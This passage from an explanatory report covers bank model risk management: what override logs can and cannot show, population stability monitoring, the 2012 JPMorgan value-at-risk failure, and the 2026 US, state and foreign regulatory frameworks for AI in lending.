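| Decline | Approve | Approve | No | Yes |

The log contains only the cases in which the advice failed to change her mind. The decisions that the advice did change look the same as ordinary agreement.

Suppose two officers each handle 1,000 files and override the tool on 50. Before seeing the tool's advice, the first officer reached a different decision from the tool on 150 files, then adopted its advice on 100 of them. The second reached a different decision on 50 files and kept to it each time. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the advice changed 100 of the first officer's decisions and none of the second's. A bank can detect this difference by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the advice, at least on a random sample of files.

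A cap on overrides makes the log even harder to interpret. An officer who has reached the cap may decline a good applicant because the rules discourage another override, and the log will record her decision as agreement with the tool.

### Monitoring, challenge and audit

Once a model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still works as expected when customers, products or the economy change. Lenders often start with the population stability index, which compares the current mix of applicants with the mix when the model was built:

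**Index = sum over bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)**

Suppose the share of applications in the lowest band rises from 20% to 30%, the middle band stays at 30%, and the top band falls from 50% to 40%. The population stability index is 0.1 × ln(1.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.8), or about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 counts as stable.

The officers would notice a large change, however, because they review the lowest band and their workload has grown by half. If the bank hires no more officers, they have a third less time for each file, and people who are short of time may rely more on advice. A bank that wants to monitor decisions as well as the model should therefore track the time spent per file and how often officers agree with the tool.

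At every stage, the bank needs what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. These experts need enough knowledge to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get it fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time doesn't have enough independence, and a junior analyst whom managers can ignore doesn't have enough standing.

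The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate output can carry high risk if people misapply or misuse it. Effective challenge could therefore extend to how officers use a score. The validator might ask why officers apply a score built for personal loans to small businesses. SR 26-2 recommends considering further analysis before extending a model to a new use like this. The validator might also ask why one branch follows the score on nearly every file, but SR 26-2 offers no specific test for this problem.

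Internal audit checks the whole process. Under SR 26-2, auditors generally assess whether the validation was rigorous and whether staff followed the bank's policies, rather than repeating the validation themselves. They might check that the inventory is complete, that validators had no part in building the model, and that someone acted on the validators' findings. Auditors may have to take on more of this responsibility in future. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported that risk managers had warned that the US is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

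### JPMorgan's trading loss in 2012

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The bank's internal task force published a detailed account in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published its own in March.

The office measured its risk by value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio will lose in a day, except on rare bad days. In January 2012 the estimate was above the limit. At the end of that month the bank approved a new model, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million.

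The validation was weak at nearly every step. The reviewers relied heavily on test results from the office that wanted the model, and back-tested it on only part of a two-month period. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the office. They approved the model even though they knew that staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably halved the volatility the model measured.

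SR 11-7 had been in place for nine months by then, and it called for independent review, back-testing and checks on how a model was implemented. The failure shows that a bank can have all these procedures on paper and still approve a badly flawed model. The reviewers lacked the standing, or perhaps the will, to delay its approval.

It is less clear how much of the loss the model caused. The task force also blamed the trading strategy, weak supervision and inadequate risk limits. While the old model was still in use, senior managers had temporarily raised the bank-wide limit instead of ordering the office to cut its positions. A correct figure might have led to smaller trades or to another increase in the limit. An investigator measuring the harm from the faulty model would need to know what the traders and their managers would have done with the correct figure, which a back-test cannot show.

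### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for what US law calls artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term covers ordinary chatbots, so a system need not surpass people to qualify. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers other AI systems.

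The framework has 16 components, from permitted uses to cybersecurity. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider:

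- **Human review.** A person may approve each output before the bank uses it ("human in the loop"), or monitor the system with the power to intervene ("human on the loop"). The right level depends on factors such as the consequences of an error, whether it is reversible, and the number of cases.
- **Monitoring.** Banks may track average performance as well as rare events that could do serious harm.
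- **Testing.** How rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be may depend on how much the use matters.
- **Model risk management.** Some of the usual principles may help, but banks may have to adapt them for systems that change quickly or answer the same question differently each time.

The OCC groups testing and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that the controls continue to work. For an AI advisory tool, the main control is usually the officer who makes the final decision. The OCC lets banks take human oversight into account when they classify a system's risk, so a tool that only advises may get a lower rating than one that acts alone. The lower rating is justified only if officers catch the tool's mistakes. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people followed 61% of the wrong advice. If loan officers did the same with a chatbot that was wrong on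 5% of files, they would follow wrong advice on about 3% of all files.

An examiner could check human review by asking for the results of tests with planted errors, or for officers' decisions before and after they saw the AI's advice. A signature on each file shows only that someone was involved. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

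The framework sets no expectations for banks, which do not have to use it to assess their own AI or their management of its risks (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, Newsroom America, 2026). They may still treat it as a checklist. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, Reuters, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding.

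Examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework appeared. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in the summer that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising it in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and were not requiring specific practices.

### State examiners and other countries

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI playbook with questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). By November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how banks document their use of AI, manage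 its risks and protect consumers (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*).

A small state bank that uses a chatbot in lending may therefore face more specific questions from its state examiner than SR 26-2 would prompt. Document requests could help an auditor of decisions if they lead banks to keep case-level logs, but they will help much less if banks respond only by writing policies on human oversight.

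Regulators in other countries have mostly kept generative AI within the same rules as other models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks approved to calculate their capital with internal models. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a chatbot that writes recommendations. The principles also treat overrides of a model's output as a kind of adjustment, which banks should document and review.

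Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would cover generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions, which would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Reliance is the criterion closest to decision quality. To rate it properly, an institution would measure how often the AI's advice changes its officers' decisions, but it could also just cite a policy that officers have the final say.

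None of the three regulators appears to expect banks to compare decisions made with a tool to those made without it. Under the UK and Canadian approaches, a bank would at least list scoring models and chatbots in the same inventory, which an auditor could use to find every tool that advises a loan officer.

### Arguments over the 2026 changes

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The case for this is strongest for small banks and minor models. A full validation may take weeks of expert work whether a model supports $5 million of loans or $5 billion, and a fixed annual schedule can take that time away from more important models. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

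Supporters of a light approach to AI can also argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely even without new rules.

Critics object mainly to the gap that the exclusion leaves. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must still face the risks. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial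 system* (Pape, 2026).

Supervisors' powers are also in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, citing growing AI-enabled risks. The policies apply to supervision in general, but they matter here because voluntary guidance works best when banks expect supervisors to notice if they ignore it.

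The November framework partly addresses the criticism by giving OCC examiners a common list of topics for the excluded systems, but it does not require banks to validate those systems. For decision quality, the loss of the passage on overrides may matter more than the exclusion of chatbots, though it has attracted less attention. Under SR 11-7, banks were at least expected to look at cases where officers and models disagreed. Even if SR 26-2 or SR 11-7 had been extended to chatbots, banks would not have had to find out whether their officers decide better with advice.

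### Whether the practice improves decisions

Model risk management probably prevents some bad decisions. A back-test can expose a score that has stopped working, and a validator can find a coding error before officers see the output. If officers follow a score closely, correcting it will correct many of their decisions. But no published trial or comparison of banks seems to measure how much the practice improves lending decisions. Failures such as JPMorgan's become public, but banks rarely publish validation reports, and the errors that validators catch leave no losses for outsiders to count.

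Researchers could test whether SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk management, improves lending decisions, because regulators adopted it at different times. The OCC and the Federal Reserve applied it to the banks they supervise in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. A study could compare how loan results changed after 2017 at FDIC-supervised banks and at similar banks that had followed the guidance for years. Some FDIC-supervised banks may have followed the guidance before then, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would also need records of individual applications, including refused ones, because default rates alone would not show whether lending decisions had improved.
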